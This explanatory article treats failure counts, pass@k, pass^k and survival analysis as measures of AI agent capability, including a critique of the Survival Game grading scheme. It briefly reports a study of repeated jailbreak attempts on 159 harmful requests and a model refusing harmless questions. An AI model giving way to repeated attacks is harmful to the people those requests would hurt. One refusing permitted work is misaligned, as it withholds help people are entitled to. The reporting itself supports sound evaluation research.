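# Failure counts and survival analysis as measures of AI capability

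## What is counted when an AI system is measured by its failures?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Usually, each system attempts each task once, a grading program marks every result right or wrong, and the researchers report the share of tasks solved, called the pass rate or pass@1. A smaller family of measures records failures instead: how many attempts fail before one succeeds, how far a system gets before it first goes wrong, or how many mistakes it can make and still finish. Much of the mathematics for such counts comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens.

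SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a well-known benchmark of the ordinary kind. Its problems come from resolved issues (mostly bug reports) in 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The system under test is an agent, a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands over many steps. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none that passed before. The pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, now hardly separates the best systems. The top three scores on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard on September 1, 2026 were 97.00%, 96.40% and 96.20%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

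### Three counts on one bug

Suppose an agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password box empty. (Anthropic uses a similar bug as its sample coding task.) An *attempt* is one complete try, in which the agent starts from the original code, works until it stops, and submits a result for testing. Anthropic calls this a trial, and some papers call it a run. An *error* is a wrong step within an attempt, such as editing the wrong file. The agent may notice the error and fix it, or the error may cause the attempt to fail.

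If an agent's first three attempts to fix a bug fail the tests and the fourth passes, its *failure count* is three. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) base a test of intelligence, the Survival Game, on this number. They write X for the number of failures before the correct solution, and take a smaller mean and variance of X as a sign of higher intelligence. An agent that fixes the bug on its first attempt has X = 0. X depends only on whether each whole attempt passes or fails, so a patch one character away from working adds as much to X as a patch that wrecks the project.

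The *time to first failure* measures how far an agent gets in a single attempt before it first fails. Attempts can be long. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an average of 28 steps on SWE-bench. If our agent takes eleven sound steps and edits the wrong file at the twelfth, it got through eleven steps before it first failed. The unit can also be minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counts the minutes a human would need for the same work, so an agent that does an hour's human work in four minutes has got through sixty. Ord's data, from the research organisation METR, record whether each task succeeded but not when the agent failed, so Ord infers the risk of failure per minute from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

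Ord explains this fall by assuming that a task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The count of *errors survived* does not depend on that assumption. Suppose our agent edits the wrong file at step 12, sees in a test run that nothing changed, and undoes the edit. At step 17 it misnames a variable and corrects it. At step 23 it deletes a check that another part of the program needs, doesn't notice, and hands in the result. The third error makes the task fail, so the attempt adds two to the count of errors survived and one to the count of failures. Its time to first failure is 11 steps if any error counts as a failure and 22 if only a fatal one does, so a study that reports this time has to state which definition it uses.

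Other things equal, a lower failure count is better. A higher count of survived errors can be a strength because it shows that the agent recovers, but this count is hard to interpret alone, since an agent that makes no errors would score zero.

### Survival, hazard and censoring

The same two functions describe all of these counts. The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that the awaited event has not yet happened after t attempts, steps or minutes. If an agent works on 100 bugs and 45 remain unfixed after two attempts at each, then S(2) = 0.45. The *hazard*, h(t), is the chance that the event happens at attempt t, given that it has not happened before. If 60 bugs remained after the first attempt and the second attempt fixes 15 of those, then h(2) = 15/60 = 0.25. Whoever knows one function can work out the other. For events that come in separate rounds, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025),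 in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, give the link as

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr)$$

In the example the first attempt has a hazard of 0.40, and (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.25) does come to 0.45.

*Censoring* means that observation stops before the event happens. An evaluator who stops after ten failed attempts on a bug knows only that the bug's failure count is at least ten. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, attributes most of the special difficulty of survival data to censoring.

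To see why, take the 45 bugs that remained after two attempts, and suppose the money runs out for 15 of them. The other 30 get a third attempt, which fixes six. The aim is to estimate what share of the original 100 would have remained unfixed if all 45 had received a third attempt. Dropping the 15 abandoned bugs from the data leaves 24 unfixed out of 85, or 28%. Counting them as unfixed gives 39%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, includes each bug only in the calculations for attempts made on it. The hazard at the third attempt is 6/30 = 0.20, so S(3) = 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, or 36%.

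That answer holds only if the abandoned bugs were about as hard as the rest. If the evaluator gave up on them because they looked hopeless, 36% is too low and makes the agent look better than it is. Clark and colleagues describe the same problem in medical trials, where patients leave because the drug makes them ill or their condition gets worse.

In medicine, the awaited event is usually bad and long survival is good, but the mathematics doesn't require this. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) includes a coma patient waking up as one of its examples, and notes that "time" can be a count of items. With failure counts, the awaited event is a success, so a bug "survives" while the agent still can't fix it, and developers want a high hazard. With time to first failure, the event is a failure and survival has its usual meaning.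 With errors survived, the event is failing the task, time advances by one with each error, and the hazard is the probability that the next error causes the task to fail.

| Count | Clock | Awaited event | Long survival means | Censored cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure count | attempts | first success | the agent keeps failing | tasks still unsolved when the budget ends |
| Time to first failure | steps or minutes | first failure | the agent keeps working soundly | attempts that finish without a failure |
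| Errors survived | errors | loss of the task | the agent keeps recovering | attempts that end in success |

The name of the Survival Game adds to the confusion because Zhan and colleagues use "survival" in its everyday sense. In their picture, the members of a species enter a room one at a time and face a question. A member that answers wrongly vanishes, and the species survives as soon as one member answers correctly. A statistician would treat that first correct answer as the event that ends survival.

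The last column of the table matters because an evaluator who discards censored cases will make an agent look better than it is on failure counts, and worse than it is on time to first failure and errors survived. The missing failure counts belong to the hardest tasks, while the missing values for the two measures taken within an attempt belong to the best attempts. For example, an attempt that succeeds after two repairs shows only that the agent can survive at least two errors.

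### From mortality tables to AI agents

Survival analysis began with death rates. In 1662, John Graunt published what may be the first life table, for London. Nobody had recorded ages at death, so he largely guessed them from the causes of death. In 1693, as Chen recounts, Edmond Halley used a table from what is now Wrocław to calculate the probability of dying within the next year (a hazard, in modern terms) and used that to price an annuity.

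According to *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis* (Aalen, Andersen and colleagues, 2010), actuaries' methods dominated survival analysis until well after the Second World War. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier's 1958 estimator suited the new clinical trials, in which doctors followed fairly small groups of patients from day to day. Wayne Nelson proposed a related estimator in 1969 for engineers who study when machines break down. David Cox's 1972 regression model let researchers estimate how a patient's treatment or other characteristics multiply the hazard.

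Clark and colleagues discuss a lung cancer trial in which 81.4% of the 86 patients who had radiotherapy alone relapsed, against 69.2% of the 78 who also had chemotherapy. These percentages are the counterpart of two pass rates, and Clark and colleagues warn that they may mislead because they leave out how long each patient stayed well. Survival curves account for that time, and they put the median time to relapse at 232 days without chemotherapy and 402 days with it.

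Researchers were late to apply these methods to AI systems. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fitted failure-event models to self-driving cars in California, counting each disengagement, when the car's automated driving was switched off during a test, as an event. Ord's essay applied the idea to language-model agents in May 2025. Later that year, Li and colleagues applied it to chat models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, sent it up to eight follow-up messages designed to sway it, and recorded the round of the first wrong answer. If the model gave no wrong answer in eight rounds, the value was censored. The analysis covered nine models and 36,951 turns of conversation.

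By 2026 the use of survival analysis was spreading. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) drew Kaplan–Meier curves for agents over episodes of at most 20 steps. The event was the agent's first "claim", a move that ended its episode. Analysts of METR's data disagreed about whether an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves they had fitted could not support the conclusion that it falls.

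### When a count measures capability

A count measures capability only if it is valid, meaning that it tracks the ability it names, ranks systems sensibly and predicts how they perform elsewhere. None of this mathematics guarantees validity. Psychologists developed the idea of validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines *construct validity* as the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. In its review of 445 language-model benchmarks, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

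A score can fail to track an AI system's ability because the tasks are faulty. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict and rejected working fixes, while others had tests too thin to catch incomplete fixes.

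Overly strict tests can distort failure counts more than pass rates. A task that rejects every correct fix lowers a pass rate by at most one task's share, but its failure count grows with every attempt and can come to dominate the average. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is most likely broken. A very large failure count is therefore at least a reason to inspect the task before drawing conclusions about the agent.

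Benchmarks that rank systems sensibly should put them in a similar order when testing the same ability, and in a less similar order when testing different ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls these by their standard names, convergent and discriminant evidence. The results so far are discouraging for ordinary benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and found that they agreed as strongly between benchmarks for different abilities as between benchmarks for the same one. For example, the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did.

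OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark had been in a model's training data and no longer predicted better real-world software work. Ord also leaves open whether a constant failure rate would appear on any tasks besides METR's.

Counting failures also requires defining failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. By their definition, a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning is a failure, while an agent that sees it lacks support for an answer and refers the matter to a human has succeeded. The tests in SWE-bench would pass the first and fail the second. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was graded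 as failing a customer-service benchmark task when it found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

Pan and colleagues also point out that developers seldom record exposure, meaning the miles, working hours or tool calls over which the failures occurred. An agent that fails ten times in twenty attempts has the same failure count as one that fails ten times in two thousand, but its failure rate is a hundred times higher.

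## What does a failure count show that a pass rate does not?

A pass rate records only the first attempt at each task, so two agents with the same pass rate can need very different numbers of attempts on the tasks they miss. However, a weak agent can have a lower mean failure count than one that solves almost every task.

### From pass@k to the failure count

Take a single task, and suppose that each of the agent's attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. For the failure count X to equal x, the first x attempts must fail and the next one must succeed:

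$$P(X = x) = (1-p)^x\,p$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of failures before the first success follows a geometric distribution with mean (1 − p)/p and variance (1 − p)/p². An agent with p = 0.5 fails once on average before it succeeds, with a variance of 2. At p = 0.2, the mean is 4 and the variance is 20. At p = 0.01, the mean is 99 and the variance is 9,900.

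The agent has at least k failures exactly when its first k attempts all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. Averaging over a benchmark therefore gives

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \text{pass@}k$$

So 1 − pass@k is the survival function S(k), with time measured in attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship, treating pass@k as the cumulative distribution of the number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem.

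The mean follows from a small trick. A failure count of three satisfies X ≥ 1, X ≥ 2 and X ≥ 3 but no later condition, so the number of these conditions that hold is X itself. Adding up their probabilities gives the mean:

$$E[X] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(X \ge k) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1 - \text{pass@}k)$$

With p = 0.5 the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which comes to 1, as before.

The rise from pass@k to pass@(k + 1) is the probability of exactly k failures before the first success. The full pass@k curve therefore determines the distribution of failure counts, and vice versa. An ordinary pass rate is only the first point on that curve, so it doesn't show how many attempts a model would need on the tasks it fails the first time.

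The geometric formula requires independent attempts. If the agent can read its own earlier failures, or if a user passes on the error messages, p changes from one attempt to the next and the formula no longer applies. Evaluators usually start every attempt from scratch, so the assumption is reasonable for benchmark data but less so for ordinary use.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. A convenient model draws each task's p from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). The parameter a controls how many tasks have p close to zero: the smaller a is, the more nearly hopeless tasks there are. The parameter b does the same for tasks with p close to one. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives

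$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a} \quad \text{for large } k$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The power of k has a simple origin. After k failed attempts, nearly all the tasks still unsolved are ones with p below roughly 1/k, and under a Beta distribution the share of such tasks shrinks like (1/k)^a.

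The mean is a sum of terms that fall like k^(−a), so it is finite only if a is greater than 1, in which case it equals b/(a − 1). The variance involves a sum of terms like k × k^(−a), so it is finite only if a is greater than 2. The Survival Game uses these two conditions to define its three levels. The probability of *exactly* k failures falls one power faster, like k^(−(a+1)), and the two exponents are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

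The parameter b, which governs the easy tasks, does not affect whether the mean or the variance is finite. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore concludes that an evaluator predicting pass@k for large k should spend most attempts on the hardest tasks. Whether the agent solves a given task 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects that prediction, although it greatly affects a pass rate.

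### Four agents

Agent A has p = 0.5 on every task. Agent B has p spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is the Beta distribution with a = b = 1. Agent C solves 99% of tasks at the first attempt and can never solve the other 1%. Agent D has p = 0.2 on every task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@10 | Mean failure count | Mean if the evaluator stops at 10 / 100 / 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99.9% | 1 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
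| B | 50% | 90.9% | infinite | 2.0 / 4.2 / 6.5 |
| C | 99% | 99% | infinite | 0.1 / 1.0 / 10.0 |
| D | 20% | 89.3% | 4 | 3.6 / 4.0 / 4.0 |

A and B have the same pass rate. B's chance of at least k failures is 1/(k + 1), so its average number of failures is the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. With a finite budget, an evaluator sees B's average keep rising as the budget grows, while A's settles at 1 almost immediately. Once the budget is large, each tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds about 2.3 failures to B's average.

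A user who keeps retrying would also notice the difference. A's chance of success is 1/2 on every attempt. B's chance on the next attempt is 1/2 at first, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. Meir and colleagues derive the general formula, which is a/(a + b + k) after k failures. B's chance falls because the easy tasks drop out as B solves them, so a task B has failed twice is probably hard. B isn't getting worse at any task. Statisticians call such hidden differences between tasks frailty, and they cause more trouble in time-horizon data.

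C solves 99 of every 100 tasks on the first attempt and never solves the other, while D fails four attempts in five. Yet C's mean failure count is infinite and D's is 4, so a ranking by the mean puts D first. If C could solve its hard tasks once in a million attempts, its mean would be about 10,000, but no practical test could distinguish the two versions of C. The ranking also depends on where the evaluator stops, because C has the lower capped average at any limit below 400 failures and D has the lower one above that.

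*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalyses public results with 10,000 attempts per problem. On 127 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the model solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than 20% of the time. At those rates, the hardest problem has a mean failure count of about 768, while the other 126 together add less than 504. That one problem therefore accounts for more than half of the benchmark's mean failure count but less than 1% of its pass rate.

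### Which ranking should a user want?

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the Survival Game "essentially ignores easy cases". They consider this a strength for work that is highly sensitive to errors, such as autonomous driving. That is hard to accept when comparing C and D. If a wrong decision causes a crash, the first failure is the one that matters, and D fails on its first attempt at 80% of tasks, compared with 1% for C. D's finite mean is no reason to prefer it as a driver. The paper's other example, proving theorems, fits much better. A proof checker catches every failed attempt, so a failure uses only computing time, which the failure count measures directly.

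The right ranking depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and what the user can do next. The pass rate suits someone who gets one attempt and can't check the result. Someone who can check results and make k attempts per task should compare pass@k at that k. C is ahead of D up to 20 attempts, and D is ahead from 21 onwards. The mean failure count suits a user who has to solve every task, however many attempts that takes. That user is better off with D, because C will never solve them all.

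Many users have a long queue of tasks and can leave a hard one for later. Meir and colleagues show that the infinite mean largely disappears for these users. They compare two ways of using a fixed number of attempts. In the first, the agent stays with each problem until it is solved. In the second, the agent tries each problem once, then moves failed problems to the back of the queue. They prove that the second method solves more problems on average, for any fixed number of attempts, whenever problems differ in difficulty. As long as new problems keep coming, it needs 1/pass@1 attempts per solved problem. A and B each need two attempts, C needs 1.01 and D needs 5, so by this measure the ordinary pass rate ranks them correctly.

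In practice, moving on after a failed attempt saves many attempts. With a small Llama model on GSM8K, trying each problem once solved 81% of the problems, while staying with each problem solved 34% with the same number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, moving on solved the same share of issues with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. But a real queue is finite, so eventually only the hard problems remain. Both methods eventually solve the same problems, so moving on only postpones the attempts that the hardest ones need, unless the user is willing to give up on them.

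### What happens when researchers keep sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models that are now far out of date, on maths, programming and formal proof tasks. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew from one to 10,000. Over that range, Gemma-2B's share rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's share rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%.

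The paper also compared costs. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. The DeepSeek agent failed more often but solved more issues for less money. A failure count treats all attempts as equal, so choosing between models also requires knowing what the attempts cost.

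These gains depend on having a way to recognise a correct answer, because without one the user doesn't know when to stop counting failures. When Brown and colleagues checked samples against reference answers for maths word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer instead, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

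Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts. On any single problem, however, the chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference with the argument used above for the Beta distribution. The chance of failure falls exponentially on each problem, but a small share of problems with tiny p stay unsolved for so long that the average falls only like a power of k. They also proved a converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). The exponent therefore describes how common very hard problems are.

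*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted Beta distributions to data from Brown and colleagues and found that *a* was typically about 0.35. Meir and colleagues measured *a* as 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Both values are far below 1, so the mean failure count is infinite if the power law continues indefinitely.

Meir and colleagues made at most 100 attempts per problem, and Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per task generally determine the pass@k curve only up to k = n. The measurements also come from fairly weak models. Meir and colleagues couldn't estimate an exponent for the two larger models they tried, because those solved nearly every problem within a few rounds. The results therefore don't establish that today's best agents have an exponent near 0.35 on the tasks people give them.

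Levi shows that a different model also fits the curves well when k is large. In this model, all problems are equally hard, but successive attempts become less and less independent. Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently, so differences in difficulty are the more natural explanation of their data. But for agents that carry notes or memories from one attempt to the next, a flattening curve might mean that the agent keeps repeating the same mistake.

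Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the exponent partly reflects the benchmark's design as well as the agent, since designers deliberately spread difficulty so that problems are neither too easy nor too hard. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) gives theoretical support for this by analysing a linear model simple enough to solve exactly. In the limiting case where the model's systematic error is negligible, the slope of its pass@k curve depends only on how common very hard cases are, and further training data doesn't change it.

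But the agent matters as well. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests, counting each successful attack as a success. Several leading models of the time produced power laws, but Llama 3 8B Instruct did not when tested on the same requests. Attackers got through on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve. The exponent depends on both the agent and the set of tasks, so you can learn little about either one alone by comparing exponents across different benchmarks.

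### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to get the same kind of request right for every customer, so one success in ten attempts is of little use. A suitable measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues used it in τ-bench (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, and later studies of consistency build on their work.

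This measure reverses the ranking of agents A and B. A completes four attempts in a row on 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of tasks, while B does so on 20% because it almost always solves many of its tasks. If two agents have the same pass rate, the one whose success rate varies more from task to task will have the lower pass@k and the higher pass^k. When attempts are independent, both measures summarise the same distribution of p, the success probability per task. For two attempts, pass^2 = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2. Neither measure is the agent's true reliability, and a report that gives only one of them can favour either A or B, depending on which it gives.

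Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 checked tasks from τ-bench. If p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeed on a task, their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

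$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

which is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail and close to 0 if they split almost evenly. Scores were low for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The formula itself has a history: Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so nobody should mix consistency figures from the two versions without checking how they were calculated.

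Under the current formula, an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want a measure that doesn't depend on ability. Low scores also overstate an agent's consistency when they are based on only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt has a true consistency of zero, but it scores 0.2 on average over five runs because chance sometimes produces four or five identical results.

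Agents look more consistent in METR's data on software and research tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. These agents tend to solve a given task either reliably or not at all, so they resemble C more than A. Requiring repeated success still greatly shortens the tasks they can handle. According to another analysis Zhao cites, agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four on tasks about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than those on which they have a 50% chance of succeeding once.

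*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming, and asked each question six times. The table compares some of the results with the values expected if every question were equally hard for the model.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@4 if equally hard | pass^4 | pass^4 if equally hard |
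|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | over 99.9% | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 99.0% | 52.6% | 22.3% |

All three models do worse than the equal-difficulty figure on pass@4 and better on pass^4, as expected if some questions are much harder for them than others. Astra closely resembles agent C. Three extra attempts raise its score by only 0.1 percentage points, so almost all its failures fall on questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Sol has a slightly lower pass rate but gains more from retrying, so it overtakes Astra on pass@4. The differences between the two models are within the margin of error, so they illustrate how a ranking can reverse but do not establish that it does here.

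Kelly and colleagues' main measure is much stricter. They group the questions into 136 families of four closely related versions, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly four times each. The five best models average 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on the family measure. Kelly and colleagues note that much of this widening is arithmetic, because a single failure in 16 answers loses the whole family. If each model's chance of success were the same on every answer and independent of its other answers, Astra would have got 70% of families and Opus 5.5 would have got 23%. They actually got 92.4% and 63.0%. What counts as a failure matters here too, since Opus 5.5 loses 4.4 points for refusing to answer some harmless questions.

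On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on the family measure comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and about half from questions with mixed results. A user who can check answers could fix the mixed results by retrying. Retrying does little for the questions that a model got wrong every time, and those questions would dominate any mean failure count.

A model that fails such a question can often answer other versions of it, which suggests that the failure does not mean the model lacks the ability. In most families where one of the 12 best models gave any wrong answer, its errors were all on one of the four versions, and it answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers between them. If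 a benchmark included only one version from this family, these models' failure counts would be very high or close to zero, depending on the version.

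## How does the Survival Game turn failure counts into a grade?

Zhan and colleagues at Tsinghua and Renmin universities published the Survival Game in February 2025. It gives an AI system one of three grades on a task, based on how quickly failure counts become rarer as they get larger. The argument for the grades has three premises: fewer failures mean more intelligence; a failure count close to the number of possible answers can be treated as infinite; and a system whose failure counts have a finite mean and variance can work without supervision.

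### Counting failures without a limit

In the thought experiment of the room, the failure count X is the number of members a species loses before one of them answers correctly. A species could get lucky or unlucky on a single question, so X is a random variable over many variants of a task. If the task is reading handwritten digits, each image is a variant, and the distribution of X gives the share of images that took no failures, one failure, two failures and so on.

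Zhan and colleagues set no limit on attempts, although a real species would run out of members. They describe the test as free of hyperparameters, which are settings a researcher has to choose, and a limit would be one. A good reason to leave it out is that whoever chose the limit could choose which agent wins, as with agents C and D in the previous section. But without a limit, Zhan and colleagues have to say what a count means when it is too large to observe.

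The premise that fewer failures mean more intelligence is reasonable if every system uses the same resources per attempt and tries to keep the number of attempts low. Otherwise the count partly reflects the resources each attempt takes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models an agent that improves partly by learning and partly by generating and testing variants. If the agent minimises its total use of resources, it generates more variants when each one takes fewer resources. It also generates more when the problem is easier, because each variant then brings a larger improvement. So an agent that tries many things may be a slow learner, or it may have an easy problem or attempts that take few resources. A coding agent that can run its tests in a second has little reason to think for ten minutes before each try, and it will probably fail more often than an equally able agent whose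 tests take an hour.

In the room, every wrong answer means the loss of a life, so everyone faces the same penalty. An evaluator could imitate this by telling each agent that failed submissions count against it. Without such an instruction, one agent may have fewer failures than another only because it was more careful with its attempts.

### When a count is treated as infinite

Zhan and colleagues call their second premise the Infinity Assumption. They imagine a monkey typing at random until it produces the works of Shakespeare. Because the vocabulary and the works are finite, trying every combination of words would eventually succeed, but it would take too many attempts to be practical, and the monkey would have shown no understanding of language. They therefore treat a failure count as infinite when it approaches the number of attempts needed to enumerate every possibility blindly, and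 as finite when it is much smaller. They compare this to treating sunlight as parallel rays because the sun is so far away relative to the size of objects on Earth. A finite count then means that the system ruled out many possibilities before it started guessing.

Taken literally, the Survival Game can't produce an infinite failure count when the set of answers is finite and no guess is repeated. A digit reader has ten possible answers, so it fails at most nine times and its mean failure count must be finite. Blind guessing without repeats has a mean of 4.5 failures and a variance of 8.25.

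The best defence of calling a finite mean "infinite" comes from research on disasters. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) study quantities such as war casualties, which can't exceed the world's population and so must have a finite mean. But if no observation comes near the limit, the data look like data from a distribution with an infinite mean, and the sample average is almost useless for estimating the true one. The same can happen with a search engine that ranks a hundred million documents. Its mean failure count is finite, but in a test of a few thousand queries, the average may jump whenever a worse query turns up. "Infinite" is fair shorthand in that case, but not when the choice is among ten digits, because a few hundred images can reveal the whole range of counts.

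Taleb and Cirillo calculate a finite "shadow mean" by transforming the data to account for the limit. They also describe two simpler methods. One cuts the distribution off at the limit and rescales what remains, and the other treats every value above the limit as equal to the limit. The choice of method can change the mean a lot. If the chance of more than x failures is 1/√x and the limit is a million, cutting the distribution off gives a mean of 1,000 failures, moving the excess to the limit gives about 2,000, and the transformation gives about 1,770.

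*Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), a reply to later work by Cirillo and Taleb on epidemics, raises this as a general objection, because there are infinitely many ways to model the cut-off and each would give a different mean. Replacing "infinite" with a large finite number would therefore bring back the kind of choice that Zhan and colleagues want to avoid. That is an argument for their approach of grading the shape of the distribution without calculating the mean.

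### The three levels

The grades depend on whether the mean and the variance of X are finite.

| Level | Mean of X | Variance of X | Decay exponent α | Interpretation by Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | infinite | infinite | 2 or less | trial and error is hopeless, so the system needs supervision |
| Capable | finite | infinite | above 2, up to 3 | the system can solve the task in principle, but unpredictably, so it still needs supervision |
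| Autonomous | finite | finite | above 3 | the system reliably finds solutions and may work alone |

For large x, the probability of exactly x failures, P(X = x), falls like x^(−α), where α is the decay exponent. It is one larger than the exponent *a* in the previous section, which described the chance of *at least* k failures. A finite mean, which required *a* above 1, therefore requires α above 2, and a finite variance, which required *a* above 2, requires α above 3.

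On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, x^(−α) is a straight line with slope −α. Zhan and colleagues draw x⁻² and x⁻³ as reference lines, which divide the plot into three regions, and read a system's level from the region in which its points fall. But the level depends on how steeply the points fall, while the region also depends on how high they lie, so a system's points can fall in the wrong region. For example, a system might solve 99.7% of variants at the first attempt and have a probability of x failures equal to 0.001 × x^(−1.5) for every x from 1 upwards. Its exponent is 1.5, so its mean is infinite and it belongs at the Limited Level. But its points lie below x⁻³ for every count under 100, in the Autonomous region. For their forecasts of model size, Zhan and colleagues compare a fitted slope with 2 and 3 instead of using the regions, which avoids this problem.

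The top grade also relies on the variance, a poor summary of data like these. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) treats war casualties as bounded and, for conflicts with casualties above a threshold of 145,000, calculates a standard deviation three times that of the sample. It warns that standard deviations and variances become unreliable with such extreme tails, and recommends measures such as the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. This criticism only partly applies to the Survival Game, which uses the slope to infer whether the variance is finite and doesn't estimate its size, but the result then depends entirely on the slope.

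### When the slope and the definition disagree

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its mean failure count is 999 and its variance is 999,000. Both are finite, so by definition it is at the Autonomous Level, but its points on the plot form an almost flat line at first. Between 10 and 100 failures, the slope corresponds to an exponent of about 0.04, far inside the Limited range. The exponent passes 3 only at about 3,000 failures, which the system reaches on 5% of tasks.

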